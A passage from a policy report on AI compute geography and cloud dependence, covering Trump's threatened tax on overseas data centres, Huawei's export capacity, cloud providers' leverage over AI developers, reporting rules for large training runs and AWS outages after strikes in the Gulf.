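But the same building can do both jobs. If Google linked all 490,000 H100e and ran them at a third of their peak rate, they would finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlled models, in about

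10²⁶ ÷ (490,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 3) ≈ 310,000 seconds, or 3.6 days

Google would find it hard to link four sites hundreds of kilometres apart, but a single site with a quarter of the chips would need only two weeks to train a frontier model. A government that wants to keep frontier training at home would have to regulate what companies run on their chips, since it cannot tell from a building permit whether a data centre will be used for that training.

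### What Trump said

Trump had objected to the Finnish plan within days of the announcement. On 14 September he posted that he was not happy with it and blamed Google's choice on the difficulty of getting permits in the United States, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026). The next day Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said he was not very worried that Google would pull out, Suopanki (2026) reports in *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*.

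Trump made the threat of 20 November at a White House news conference after returning from Asia. "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," he said, then added that they could, but would pay the tax. He also said he would not allow the Finnish project, according to Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*. He admitted he had not told his staff. He gave no rate or date, and did not say whether the tax would cover existing sites.

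Trump's stated reason was that "China will take all of them". At the same event he said the United States was ten years ahead of China in chipmaking (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies*). A country that far behind seems unlikely to take every data centre. He may have meant that Chinese companies would rent them, which is a real concern, but BIS had just issued a rule against that.

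The tax also lacks a legal basis. Under the US Constitution, Congress levies taxes, and Trump did not say whether he would ask it for one. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Many of them won on promises to restrain data centres, so they have little reason to pass a law meant to bring more data centres to the US.

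BIS can't easily do this through export licences, because nobody needs one to equip a data centre in Finland. The Diffusion Rule's 50% cap on approved US companies' compute abroad would have given it a way, but BIS had formally repealed the rule the day before Trump spoke. Google's Finnish plan would not have come near the cap anyway.

### Reactions, and what has followed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department would collect any tax, said two days later that he had not discussed it with the president. He took the remark as a wish to prevent a major transfer of technology abroad, like the earlier move of chipmaking to Asia.

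Smith said Trump's point was important but needed nuance, and that there was room to discuss keeping the training of the most advanced models in the United States. This would be a small concession for Microsoft, since most of its foreign sites run cloud services.

Canada has a lot at stake, because Alberta hopes to attract $100 billion of AI data centres, mostly from US companies. Jaxson Khan, a former federal adviser who now runs an AI company, expects the threat to "blow over" once the technology companies have lobbied the White House (Riehl, *Trump doesn't want US data centres built in Canada*). Alberta said it would wait and see.

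Some people in the Gulf saw an opening. David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, told The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) that unpredictable US policy is a risk but also "a tremendous opportunity", because companies may look for more stable places to host their services. The head of Strataphy, a Saudi cooling company, said it would be "fantastic news" if the restrictions also covered his American competitors, though he doubted they would.

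The White House repeated the remarks in its summary of the briefing, but Stan (2026) points out in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* that none of its releases that day contained a policy. By early December there was no public sign of a bill, an order or a tax rate.

The rest of the administration kept helping companies build abroad. Four days before the threat, the Commerce Department had announced its first 33 export packages, which can include cloud services. Three days after it, the department agreed to authorise 200,000 chips for data centres that US companies operate in Qatar. If Trump imposed his tax, those companies might have to pay it when they used their authorisations.

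Officials could reconcile the two policies by selling chips to foreign owners while stopping American companies from building abroad. Nobody has proposed this, and it would be an odd choice, because the chips would still go abroad but without the operators the United States finds easiest to supervise. Trump also signalled some reluctance about sharing, saying the United States would join a new AI accelerator with Australia, India and Japan only "on a limited basis".

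### The case for spreading compute

Trump's own complaint about permits supports the first argument for building abroad, that the United States may not be able to build fast enough. If an American town refuses a data centre, taxing a Finnish alternative adds no capacity in the United States, and the company may end up with less compute in total. The Senate passed a bill on 19 November to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, which would address the shortage more directly. But the shortage has not yet driven most construction abroad. Epoch AI estimates that the US share of new AI compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

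American companies also earn money from foreign sites. Based on Epoch AI's cost breakdown, about $10 billion of Google's $15.1 billion would go to servers and networking. Much of that would go to American chip and equipment designers, although factories in Taiwan and elsewhere make the hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company receives about 40% of large cloud providers' capital spending. The share is probably lower at Google because it uses its own chips. The Finnish subsidiary then sells services to European customers and sends the profits to its US parent.

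The argument about goodwill is harder to quantify. The Diffusion Rule exempted Finland from the quotas that CSIS expected Poland to resent. Finland is also a member of Pax Silica, so a penalty for building there would fall on a country that Washington has just asked to cooperate on AI supply chains. Europeans already want more control over their data. TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* points out that US companies could lose foreign customers faster if they had to keep their facilities at home. A customer who must keep data in Europe would need a provider that is allowed to build there.

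Michael Kratsios argues for getting American technology in place early, and Nvidia argues against export controls. Both arguments depend on China being able to supply what American companies do not, which is still mostly untrue for chips.

### Could China fill the gap?

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said the company could not meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full international expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei sends limited volumes to "some countries where demand is particularly strong", but Xu did not name them or say how many chips they get.

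That is still a change from January 2025, when Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its advanced AI chips. Huawei also says it has shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems of many linked chips, to over 370 customers. The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* notes that the company did not give the number of chips in each system or a breakdown of shipments, so it is unclear how many went abroad.

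Most of the other evidence is about plans. *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. In June, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) reported that Huawei's cloud division was considering Ascend chips for its Latin American data centres.

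Malaysia is the most concrete case. It is weighing Huawei's Ascend 910C for a national AI cloud worth $494 million, although the United States has warned about those very chips, according to Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*. Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, adds that the government had announced no decision and that the number of chips was unclear. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, the budget would buy about

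0.494 ÷ 38 ≈ 0.013 gigawatts

The project's 13 megawatts are about 2% of the capacity CSIS expected ByteDance alone to lease in Malaysia by 2027. Huawei could supply a project of this size without much difficulty, but it could not replace the American chips in Malaysia's commercial data centres.

Huawei's chips are also slower, though the gap is smaller than some comparisons suggest. Tom's Hardware lists the Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, at 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and Nvidia's H200, from 2023, at 4 quadrillion. The Nvidia figure appears to include the doubling from sparsity. Without it, an H200 manages about 2 quadrillion, so the 960DT would equal roughly one H100e if Huawei's figure is for dense data. It would still have only about 40% of the computing power of the Nvidia B300s at Abilene, and Nvidia's next chip, the R200, is several times faster again. Huawei makes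 up for this by linking more chips, which uses more electricity, a serious handicap where electricity is expensive but a minor one in the Gulf.

Huawei's chip shortage could ease, because it plans faster chips each year to 2029 and Chinese factories may expand. Huawei would also have more Ascends to export if Chinese companies bought many of the H200s that BIS may now license for China.

China can already compete in open-weight models and, through Huawei's business in Saudi Arabia, in cloud services. Chinese companies also compete for data centre sites. Google, Microsoft and TikTok are together betting more than $30.2 billion on Finland, according to the headline figure in *Meet the data center capital of Europe* (Hong, 2026). If Google gave up its Muhos site, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, might want the land and the grid connection. But because ByteDance has its headquarters in China, sellers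 would need a US licence to supply the site with advanced American chips.

So in 2026 a tax on Google would more likely leave Finland with fewer AI chips, or with Nvidia chips bought by a European or Gulf company, than with a large Huawei data centre. The argument for spreading American compute quickly to keep China out is stronger for small government projects and for sales in 2028 or later.

### The case for keeping the frontier at home

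Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Joe Biden, argued in 2025 for keeping frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries. One reason was the risk that someone would steal a model's weights and so get the result of a training run without paying for it. Training at home protects the weights only until the developer runs the model abroad, because every site that runs it needs a copy. The developer could serve everyone from America with a short delay, but it would lose customers whose data must stay in their own country.

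A data centre's location also matters more for theft by staff or by a host government with physical access than for theft by hackers, who can attack a server in Texas from anywhere. The Diffusion Rule relied on secure buildings run by companies from trusted countries. This was more precise than a ban, and Finland would easily have qualified.

The risk of chips being diverted to China is a strong reason for caution in Southeast Asia, where Ryan Fedasiuk sees major hubs for this traffic. But a company that installs chips in its own buildings for its own services, as Google does, has far less opportunity and reason to pass them on.

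Bessent's comparison with chipmaking concerns dependence. The United States came to rely on Taiwanese factories that take years to replace. A Finnish data centre that serves Europeans creates no such dependence, because Americans do not need it for their own services. The comparison would fit if US developers trained most of their best models abroad, but they are not close to that, with 78% of new compute going to the United States.

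A host country does gain influence over the company, however. Finland's environmental regulator halted work on two of Google's sites with a single order. 何 reports that an expert group commissioned by the Finnish foreign ministry now wants Finland to use this influence deliberately. The group counts more than €67 billion in planned or current data-centre investment, mostly from American companies. It advises Finland to make companies compete for land and grid connections by offering research jobs and laboratories, and to agree the same conditions with its Nordic neighbours so that the countries do not undercut each other. Vili Lehdonvirta of Aalto University, a member of the group, warned that if Finland collected only rent, the money would soon be spent. None of this threatens American security, but it supports Trump's suspicion that other countries want a larger share of the benefits.

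Data centres abroad are also exposed to war, as Iran's strikes on two Amazon sites in the UAE showed. For Finland, which borders Russia, the same expert group suggests putting some data centres underground, using the country's experience with more than 50,000 civil defence shelters. The risk of attack is more a reason to keep backups of important models elsewhere than to avoid building near a hostile border.

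Jobs are the simplest argument, and Trump makes it often. Google estimates that its Finnish investment will support 37,000 jobs during construction and 7,000 a year afterwards, counting suppliers and the shops where workers spend their wages. It also expects the investment to add an average of €3.6 billion a year to Finland's economy during construction, about 1.2% of the country's output.

The same money would have much less effect in the United States. UBS economists estimate that the largest technology companies will spend as much as $1.8 trillion on AI next year. Google's $7.5 billion a year in Finland is 0.4% of that. American electricians are already scarce, so building the project at home would probably raise their wages more than it raised employment. WFTV reports that imports, especially of chips, offset much of the economic gain from data centres anywhere in the country.

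### Location, ownership and use

Most of these arguments concern only where a data centre is, who owns it or who uses it. Those about power shortages, construction jobs, war damage and data-location laws are about location. Profits and Washington's ability to question the managers depend mainly on ownership. The argument about Chinese companies' access to computing power is about use. Theft of model weights involves all three, because the thief might be on the staff, in the host government or among the customers.

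As Trump described it, his tax would apply to data centres that Americans own abroad, regardless of use. Some cases suggest how it would work, though details are not available.

| Data centre | Location | Owner of the chips | User | Would the tax apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Muhos site | Finland | Google | Google's services and customers | yes |
| Stargate UAE | Abu Dhabi | probably G42 | OpenAI | unclear, because US companies help to build it |
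| Sines campus | Portugal | Nscale | Microsoft | probably not |
| Servers that reportedly trained Kimi K3 | Thailand | not public | Moonshot, a Chinese developer | only if a US company built the site |
| Rented servers in Texas | United States | a US cloud provider | a Chinese company | no |

Under the tax, Google would pay for a site in an allied country that mainly serves Europeans, while a Chinese developer renting computing power in Texas, or from a local operator in Thailand, would not be affected. That makes sense if the aim is jobs, but the tax would miss almost all the relevant cases if the aim is to keep China from getting computing power.

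BIS's November rule fits the second aim better, because the data centre control depends on who uses the chips. But it too mixes the categories, since its country licence depends on location and its American exemption depends on ownership.

Smith's distinction between frontier training and cloud services would base policy more on how chips are used. To enforce it, the government would need to know what companies run on their chips, whether in Finland or Texas, perhaps through reports on any training run above a set size. It could then limit training abroad without restricting the servers that handle Finnish hospital records.

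A tax on building would also be easy to avoid. Microsoft already uses chips that Nscale owns at Sines, and Google could rent from a European company in the same way. The data centre would still be in Europe and serve the same customers, but a foreign company would own the chips, and Washington would have less control over them.

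## What cloud providers can do to those who depend on them

A company that rents its chips avoids the cost of a data centre, but the owner decides how many chips it gets, at what price and for how long. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, described this dependence in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The report draws on internal documents from Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and from Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC blacked out most names to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which provider did what.

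Two of the commissioners voted to publish the findings but objected to the chapter on possible harm to competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, told readers to skip it or to read it "with tremendous skepticism". Three days later President Trump made him the FTC's chairman. Ferguson's objection had some basis, since staff had studied only three partnerships and conceded that they could not assess the effect on competition. The documents are useful even to readers who doubt the predictions, but the companies have since rewritten much of what staff described.

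### Who gets chips when they are short

In one of the FTC's documents, a provider complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips and hoarding them. In 2023 a provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups, which needed chips in bursts to train their models but could not commit to long contracts. Some developers waited months for chips.

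The providers blamed limited supply. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was "constrained on AI capacity", and Amazon said in October that it was mainly short of chips. That is probably true, but in a shortage a provider has to choose which customers to serve, and those with multi-year contracts are the safer choice. The FTC did not show that any provider turned start-ups away to protect its partner, and could not tell whether the start-ups' position had improved since 2023.

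Large developers have the same worry. Anthropic warned in its stock-market listing prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

SpaceX has been more open about this than the big clouds. In May 2026 it rented Anthropic the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. Elon Musk said the lease ran for 180 days, after which either side could end it with 90 days' notice, though many reports described a three-year deal. SpaceX had asked for the short term because it "might need it back" if compute became very scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Musk also promised a "reasonable off-ramp".

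The companies have since enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments reaching about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. The periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), so SpaceX could take the chips back between April and June. Ninety days is very little time to replace them, since installing new chips alone can take that long.

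SpaceX would also lose a great deal of money. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, brought in 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Musk said in November that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen. Neither side had publicly given notice by mid-November.

### Fees, minimum payments and the cost of leaving

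Cloud providers earn money from developers by renting them chips and by selling the developers' models to cloud customers for a fee. An Amazon customer, for example, can buy Anthropic's Claude through its existing account. Amazon bills the customer, keeps its fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales, about $2.16 billion, through Amazon and Google. It paid them roughly $351 million, or 16 cents on the dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). In the first half of 2026 the clouds' share of sales was 48%, and the fees that Anthropic paid to its sales partners rose by $2.7 billion, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter and presumably lower in the first, so sales through the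 clouds came to at most

0.48 × 2 × 11.6 ≈ $11.1 billion

The increase alone is 24% of that. If nearly all of it went to the cloud companies, their cut has risen by half or more since 2025. But the sales partners include other companies, and Anthropic does not say how it divides the fees among them.

Anthropic presents the arrangement as an advantage because it reaches more customers than any one company easily could alone. Anthropic says over 100,000 customers run Claude on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models.

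Leaving a provider also costs money, mostly because of minimum payments. Anthropic has promised at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Together, these commitments equal nearly six years of Anthropic's revenue at the rate of the second quarter of 2026. It can cancel most of these contracts only for a serious breach that the provider fails to correct. Anthropic has the opposite problem with SpaceX, which can leave too easily.

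Developers also have to adapt their software to each provider's machines. Code written with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, does not run on other companies' chips, and Amazon's equivalent works only on Amazon's. The FTC's best-known example of a slow move between clouds rests on thin evidence. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. FTC staff inferred that the move was still under way 17 months later because one change to the public code of GPT-2, an old model, was labelled "move to azure". That change may have been routine cleanup.

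Anthropic can run its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD because it spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip. Even so, it says in its prospectus that moving to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming". A start-up with ten engineers would find it harder. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said when Amazon and Anthropic expanded their deal in April 2026 that Amazon's own chips perform well at a much lower cost. He may well be right, but a customer that wants the saving has to depend on Amazon's chips.

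### Which models a customer can buy

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell other developers' models alongside their own, so they could favour their own with better prices, earlier release or more prominence. The FTC found that at least one provider tracked how often customers chose its models over others on its platform, and used the figures in business decisions. Shops do something similar. Anthropic's prospectus mentions favouritism as a risk but doesn't say it has happened.

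The evidence of exclusivity is much clearer. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and became its only cloud provider. The companies dropped that requirement in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), but Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's programming interface, which other companies use to build its models into their products. As late as February 2026, Microsoft (2026) said that Azure was still the only cloud for "stateless" requests, in which the model retains nothing from earlier requests. OpenAI's new agreement with Amazon involved a "stateful" service, presumably to avoid that restriction.

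On 27 April the companies gave this up as well. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI may now sell all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which lasts until 2032, is no longer exclusive. New products will still appear on Azure first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, now up to a fixed total, and Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI.

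Microsoft had defended exclusivity by citing Azure's security and worldwide network, and it said the new terms would give it and OpenAI flexibility. Under those terms, a hospital that keeps its records with Amazon might be able to use an OpenAI model without a second cloud contract.

The FTC had already seen a stricter version of the promise to release first on Azure. One developer could not release a model itself before offering it on its partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its own customers. One provider also sought equal treatment on prices, marketing and commissions for sales staff.

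### Shares in return for compute

In the basic deal, a cloud provider invests in a developer, and the developer promises to spend money on the provider's cloud. The FTC called this "circular spending". The deal limits the provider's risk because, if the developer fails, the provider can rent the data centre to someone else. One provider wrote that it would then at least recover the cost of the equipment.

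At least one company has publicly denied that the investment depends on the cloud contract and said that separate teams negotiated the two. The documents suggest otherwise. One provider listed the chance of a large spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

The deals have grown much larger since then. The table compares what each provider has invested or conditionally promised with what the developer must spend.

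| Deal | Provider's investment | Developer's spending | Spending per dollar invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic, 2023 | up to $4 billion | $4 billion | $1.00 |
| Google and Anthropic, 2023 | $2.55 billion | at least $3 billion | $1.20 |
| Amazon and OpenAI, February 2026 | up to $50 billion | $138 billion | $2.80 |
| Google and Anthropic, October 2026 | up to $43 billion | $114.5 billion | $2.70 |
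| Amazon and Anthropic, October 2026 | up to $33 billion | $110 billion | $3.30 |

In 2023, cloud providers' investments in AI developers roughly covered the developers' cloud bills. They now cover about a third, so developers must get the rest from customers or other investors. The deals are therefore less circular than critics often suggest, but riskier for a developer whose sales fall short.

Amazon is paying OpenAI $15 billion at first and another $35 billion once OpenAI meets certain conditions. According to a report cited by Tom's Hardware, these may include a stock-market listing or an undefined "AGI milestone" (AGI means AI that can do most of what people can). OpenAI has to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips.

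Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic by early 2026, and in an April filing it valued its stake at about $74 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon now holds roughly 9% of Anthropic, plus loans that it could convert into another 11%. Its contract limits it to 12%, but Amazon can waive the limit. Google holds at least 6.6%, and its limit is 14.99%, which it can also waive.

A cloud provider's stake in an AI developer gives it less control than the size of the stake suggests. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes when the FTC examined them, and Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. A stake also gives the provider a reason to keep the developer supplied with computing power, because it profits from the developer's success even when the two compete. Developers in which no cloud company owns shares lack this protection. The FTC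 thought a provider might limit their access to chips to help its partner, but had no proven example.

### What a provider can see

A provider always knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long. It also knows which models its customers buy, including those from developers it has no partnership with. Microsoft's catalogue had nearly 1,700 models in May 2024.

Cloud providers that partner with AI developers see much more of those developers' business. At least one provider received weekly revenue figures from its partner, and at least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. One provider called its partnership a "crystal ball" into what AI infrastructure would need in future. Another hoped the partnership would serve as a bridge until its own model was competitive.

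The providers also had less suspicious reasons for this. Engineers at both companies had to fix failures together, and Anthropic advises Amazon on designing Trainium chips, which helps both. But a contract that lets engineers discuss chips can't stop them from learning about business plans. In 2026 Anthropic still warned investors that the cloud companies could see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could influence how they allocate compute.

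### Cutting a customer off

Microsoft was the provider in the three best-known cut-offs of 2025, and each had a different cause.

In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions over the International Criminal Court's investigations of Americans and Israelis, naming the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss service. Microsoft disputes the common claim that it cut off the court, saying it never stopped or suspended its services to the court and was in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. That statement leaves unclear whether Microsoft or the court's own staff switched off his email. Either way, the disconnection resulted from the US sanctions, which forbid American companies to serve a listed person.

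Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft. The EU sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that no American or Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month and said it was discussing continuity of service with the European Commission. Microsoft had some reason to be careful, because EU sanctions bind its European subsidiaries. But the sanctions did not change between the suspension and the restoration, so Microsoft evidently had a choice about how broadly to read them.

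In the third case, Microsoft enforced its own terms of service. The Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. On 25 September Microsoft said it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because it does not allow mass surveillance of civilians. It said it had checked its own business records, not the customer's data. The ministry kept its other Microsoft services. The Guardian also reported that the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud, so the decision may have been mainly an inconvenience.

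A customer's options depend on who made the decision. Nayara could take Microsoft to court and got its email back in about a week. Khan could not have solved his problem by suing Microsoft or switching to another American provider, because all of them must comply with the same sanctions. A company acting on its own terms, however, need not follow any procedure beyond its contract, and many customers will have less influence than a large refinery or an army.

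In May 2026, Musk claimed an unusually broad right of this kind, writing that SpaceX could take back its chips if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The official announcement of the deal did not mention such a right, according to Fortune (2026). The software developer Simon Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm. SpaceX may not need this right, since from early 2027 it can give notice to end the deal without stating a reason.

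Governments are also pushing operators to drop customers. BIS's November rule, for example, pushes them to drop large Chinese customers. Data centre operators abroad are in much the same position as Microsoft was with Nayara, because dropping a customer is safer for them when they are unsure how far a rule goes.

### How far rivalry limits these powers

OpenAI's position has improved most, from one cloud provider in 2023 to at least five now. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights because OpenAI needed more compute than one company could supply and others were eager to sell it. Anthropic is also less dependent on any one supplier because its software assigns jobs to different chips, according to Forlini.

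New providers have given customers more choice. CoreWeave hardly mattered in AI a few years ago. SpaceX built its data centres for its own models, but according to Epoch AI it now rents capacity to Anthropic and even to Google, the largest owner of AI chips.

Developers are also getting their own capacity. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside partners find land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips inside. It has agreed to $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom, which helps to design Google's chips. Anthropic wants to depend less on its older suppliers, Google and Amazon, but both may help to finance the plan. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

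Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed on 19 November. That is around 9% of the $901 billion it has promised to spend, nearly all of which is for compute and infrastructure, so it will rely on lenders and suppliers for years. It also told investors that TSMC, which makes the chips, has at times been unable to meet demand, and owning a data centre does not help with chip shortages.

All this is good evidence that providers cannot dictate terms to a customer worth a hundred billion dollars, but much weaker evidence that they cannot do so to a university or a ten-person start-up. Small customers gain from being able to buy the same model on several clouds, and they can rent a few chips from a specialised cloud when the large ones are full. But they cannot order a gigawatt of capacity from a rival or negotiate a longer notice period, and they often cannot pay for capacity years ahead.

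### Providers as checkpoints for governments

The same records that show a provider who its customers are can also help a government find out who is training a powerful model. Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers could secure models, keep records, verify what customers report and sometimes enforce rules. Much of this would not require reading any customer's data. At a third of its peak rate on 8-bit numbers, an H100 would need

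10²⁶ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 3) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or 42 million hours

to do the work of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. No provider would overlook a bill for 42 million chip-hours. A start-up that rents eight H100s for a month uses 5,760.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and owners report clusters that could do 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,500 H100s. It also called for cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

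In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, ensure that foreign resellers did the same, and report those customers' large AI training runs. A second proposal, in September, would have required AI developers and owners of large computing clusters to report to BIS every quarter, with developers also reporting on their safety tests. The same year, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down that customer's work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

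Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had completed either rule. He could have kept the identity checks, because they had a second legal basis in an order on cyberattacks that he had signed on the last full day of his first term. BIS returned to customer checks in November 2026, but only for data centres abroad, and the new rule relies on licences rather than reports of training runs.

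The case for such checks is strongest for very large runs. Few customers would have to report, and they could easily afford it. Their governments would learn of a dangerous project early enough to ask questions.

Identity checks for everyone are harder to defend. The January proposal covered foreign customers who rented a single server, and a student in Nairobi may not have the documents that an American company expects. A provider earns little from such a customer and would risk a penalty for serving one, so it may refuse. Banks have refused small clients in poor countries for similar reasons under anti-money-laundering rules.

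Governments could also use the records for purposes other than safety. If Microsoft could learn enough about an Israeli intelligence unit from its own business records to end some of the unit's services, a government with the same kind of records could learn a good deal about a newspaper or an opposition party. A law could reduce this danger by limiting reports to very large customers and forbidding other uses of the data, but customers would have to trust the government to obey it.

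Governments that rely on providers in this way have a reason to prefer a few large ones, which are easier to supervise than hundreds of small ones. The Diffusion Rule and BIS's November rule both favoured American cloud companies over local competitors abroad. This doesn't mean supervision requires concentration, since governments already make thousands of banks check their customers.

Competition among cloud companies makes it harder to detect large training runs through their reports. If a developer splits a run of 10²⁶ operations equally among three clouds, each handles only a third of it, and none would have to report. Developers still prefer to train in one place, so few would do this without a reason. A developer that owns its chips has no provider to report it. As Anthropic and others build their own capacity, checks by cloud companies will cover less of the most advanced training.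 BIS's proposal of September 2024 avoided the problem by having developers and cluster owners report directly. Under such a rule, the government would need the cloud companies mainly to find customers who had not reported, and for that it would have to add up records from all of them.

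## When a cloud region is attacked or fails

A customer can lose its servers and data even if nobody decides to cut it off. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit data centres in the Gulf run by Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Six months later AWS told customers that it could not recover some of their data. Earlier, in October 2025, a software fault disrupted AWS's Northern Virginia region for more than 14 hours.

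### How a region is built

AWS divides its cloud into regions, such as the UAE or Northern Virginia, and each region into "availability zones". A zone is one or more data centres, with power and cooling separate from those of the other zones. Zones in the same region are typically within about 100 kilometres of each other. At that distance a fire or power cut should not affect two of them, yet a signal can go there and back through fibre in about

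2 × 100 ÷ 200,000 = 0.001 seconds

A database can therefore wait until a second zone has a copy before it confirms a save. Frankfurt is about 5,000 kilometres from the Gulf, so waiting for a copy there would take at least 50 times as long. Databases usually send copies to distant regions after confirming the save, so those copies may lack the latest changes.

AWS's main storage service, S3, automatically spreads data over several zones. A rented server is in one zone, so the customer has to arrange a replacement elsewhere. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that customers are also responsible for their own remote backups.

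Spare servers cost much more than spare copies of data. A company that always needs 300 servers and uses three zones must rent 150 in each, or 450 in total, to keep running if one zone fails. To keep running if two fail, it must rent 300 in each, or 900 in total. It can save money by renting replacements only in an emergency, but then it has to compete for them with everyone else who has lost servers.

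### The strikes in the Gulf

At about 4:30 in the afternoon of 1 March, the day after the war began, objects struck a data centre in zone 2 of AWS's UAE region and started a fire, AWS (2026) reported on its status page. The fire brigade shut off the power, including the generators. (NewsGhana's *Iran Strikes Tech Infrastructure After Threatening Nvidia, Apple and Google* (2026) puts the strike before dawn, probably because AWS gives times for the US west coast.)

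At first the design worked. S3 ran normally, and applications that customers had spread across the zones kept running. AWS advised other customers to restore their systems in one of the two remaining UAE zones or in another region. Demand in the remaining zones rose so much that some customers had to wait for servers or accept a different type.

About 17 hours after its first notice, AWS reported trouble in a second UAE zone, zone 3. It had reported problems three minutes earlier in a zone in Bahrain, its other Gulf region. Customers who had moved to zone 3 on AWS's advice had to move again. Customers could still have used the 17 hours between the two UAE reports to copy data out of the region, although TeleGeography calls the loss of the two zones simultaneous.

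With two of three zones down, nobody could start a new server anywhere in the UAE region. Errors in S3 and in DynamoDB, a widely used AWS database, disrupted many services built on them. AWS listed Bedrock, its platform for AI models, among the affected services. The outages also affected some banking operations, according to *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored From Iran War* (Dalatey, 2026).

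Companies could also be affected without having a contract with Amazon. MongoDB, an American database company, runs customers' databases on AWS and other clouds. In a May notice, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), MongoDB told customers that it could not move or restore workloads in Bahrain, and that there was no way to recover data held only there.

AWS at first expected repairs to take hours, then at least a day. By 30 April it expected them to take several months. Reuters reported a second disruption in Bahrain in March, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). NewsGhana, citing the Financial Times, reports another strike on 1 April. AWS says that a second Bahraini zone failed in April and took down the whole region, but that most customers had already left.

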